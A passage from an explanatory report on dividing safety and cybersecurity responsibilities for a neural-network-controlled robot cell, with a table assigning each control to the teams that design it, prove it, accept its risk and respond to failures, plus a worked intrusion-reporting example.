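Triton is the most relevant case because the plant consulted cybersecurity specialists only after repeated failures. A rule requiring both the safety and security teams to account for any unexplained stop might have exposed the intruders two months earlier, though the security team could have missed them too.

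The investigation into the 2003 loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*, a safety failure rather than a security one, found that NASA's safety staff depended for funding on the shuttle programme whose decisions they were supposed to check. The investigators recommended an independent authority that would own the technical requirements and decide on every exception. For the same reason, a production manager who wants fewer stoppages should not approve a shorter stop distance.

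Official guidance leaves companies a lot of freedom in how they organise safety and security. The car standards ISO 26262 and ISO/SAE 21434 both call for communication between safety and cybersecurity but don't prescribe an organisational structure. A British code of practice on the two subjects, which the Institution of Engineering and Technology wrote with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, makes the board accountable for both. Such guidance reflects long experience of what seemed to work, which is weaker evidence than a comparison of results.

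For the few controls that both disciplines rely on, the best choice seems to be one accountable person and two approvals, one from a safety engineer and one from a security engineer. This keeps the specialists independent and gives each control a named person who is answerable for it. It also causes delay, which is worst when the engineers disagree about an urgent patch. The builders can limit the delay by letting either engineer stop the cell or disconnect it from the network, while still requiring both to agree before anyone restarts it, loads new software or weakens a protection. Controls that serve only one discipline, such as the brakes or the encryption of customer records, can stay with one department.

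A workshop with 12 employees won't have separate security and safety departments. Its owner can still name one person for each control and pay an outside specialist for any approval that no one on staff is competent to give.

### An allocation for the robot cell

The table below applies this to the cell. It combines the legal duties with the engineering arguments. No standard sets this division of work, and other builders could reasonably choose a different one. The table is for an integrator that is legally the manufacturer and has both a safety team and a security team. "Accepts the remaining risk" means decides that the risk is tolerable. A company that accepts the risk still has its legal duties.

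| Control | Who designs it | Who proves it | Who accepts the remaining risk | Who acts when it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop logic | Integrator's safety team | Safety team, with an independent assessor; security team tries to alter the program | Integrator | Owner stops the cell; integrator corrects the fault in every cell it has sold |
| Sensor truthfulness | Safety team chooses the sensors; security team identifies which ones an intruder could reach | Both teams, with faults and false readings | Integrator for the design; owner for conditions in the workshop | Owner's technician stops the arm and checks for wear and tampering |
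| Weight signing | Network supplier and integrator's security team | Security team, by trying to load altered weights | Integrator | Integrator blocks the update; owner keeps the last approved version or stops the cell |
| Bypass access | Safety team sets the conditions for movement; security team designs the lock | Both teams, in one test | Integrator for the design; owner for the choice of keyholders | Owner stops the arm and withdraws access |
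| Adversarial training | Network supplier | Safety team measures ordinary misses; security team attacks the network | Integrator | Monitor stops the arm; supplier retrains the network |
| Updates | Integrator | Security team checks the origin; safety team checks the effect on the stop | Integrator; owner for any delay in installing them | Owner disconnects the cell; integrator supplies a corrected version |
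| Incident reports | Integrator and owner agree on contacts in advance | Both, by rehearsing a report | Nobody, because the law sets the deadlines | Owner tells the integrator; integrator tells the authorities and other owners |

The integrator accepts most of the remaining risk because it chose how the parts work together. The owner accepts the risks that depend on the site, such as those from people who hold keys. The network supplier accepts none of the risk to people in the workshop, since it can't see the monitor that limits the harm from a miss. It should still answer to the integrator for the accuracy of its test results, and the contract should include that duty.

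Adversarial training is the control most likely to cause an argument. The supplier may prefer the network that scores best on ordinary pictures, while the integrator's security team may want the one that is harder to fool. The integrator has to choose because only the integrator can weigh both kinds of miss, accidental and adversarial, against the monitor's failure rate.

False sensor readings need the most care in practice, because they don't show what caused them. If the technician finds a sensor pointing the wrong way, she may simply straighten it. She should also record its position and check who has been in the workshop, since the next false reading may come from a sensor that hasn't visibly moved.

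As an example of the last row, suppose a technician finds at 9 a.m. on a Monday that somebody has logged in with the factory password and set the stop distance to 0.2 m. She stops the arm and phones the integrator at 10 a.m. If the integrator confirms the intrusion during the call, its early warning is due by 10 a.m. on Tuesday and its full notification by 10 a.m. on Thursday. It must also warn its other customers, whose cells may have the same password. If the technician tells only the production manager, and he changes the setting back to 1.0 m and restarts the arm, the integrator never learns of the attack, its deadlines never start, and its other customers get no warning.
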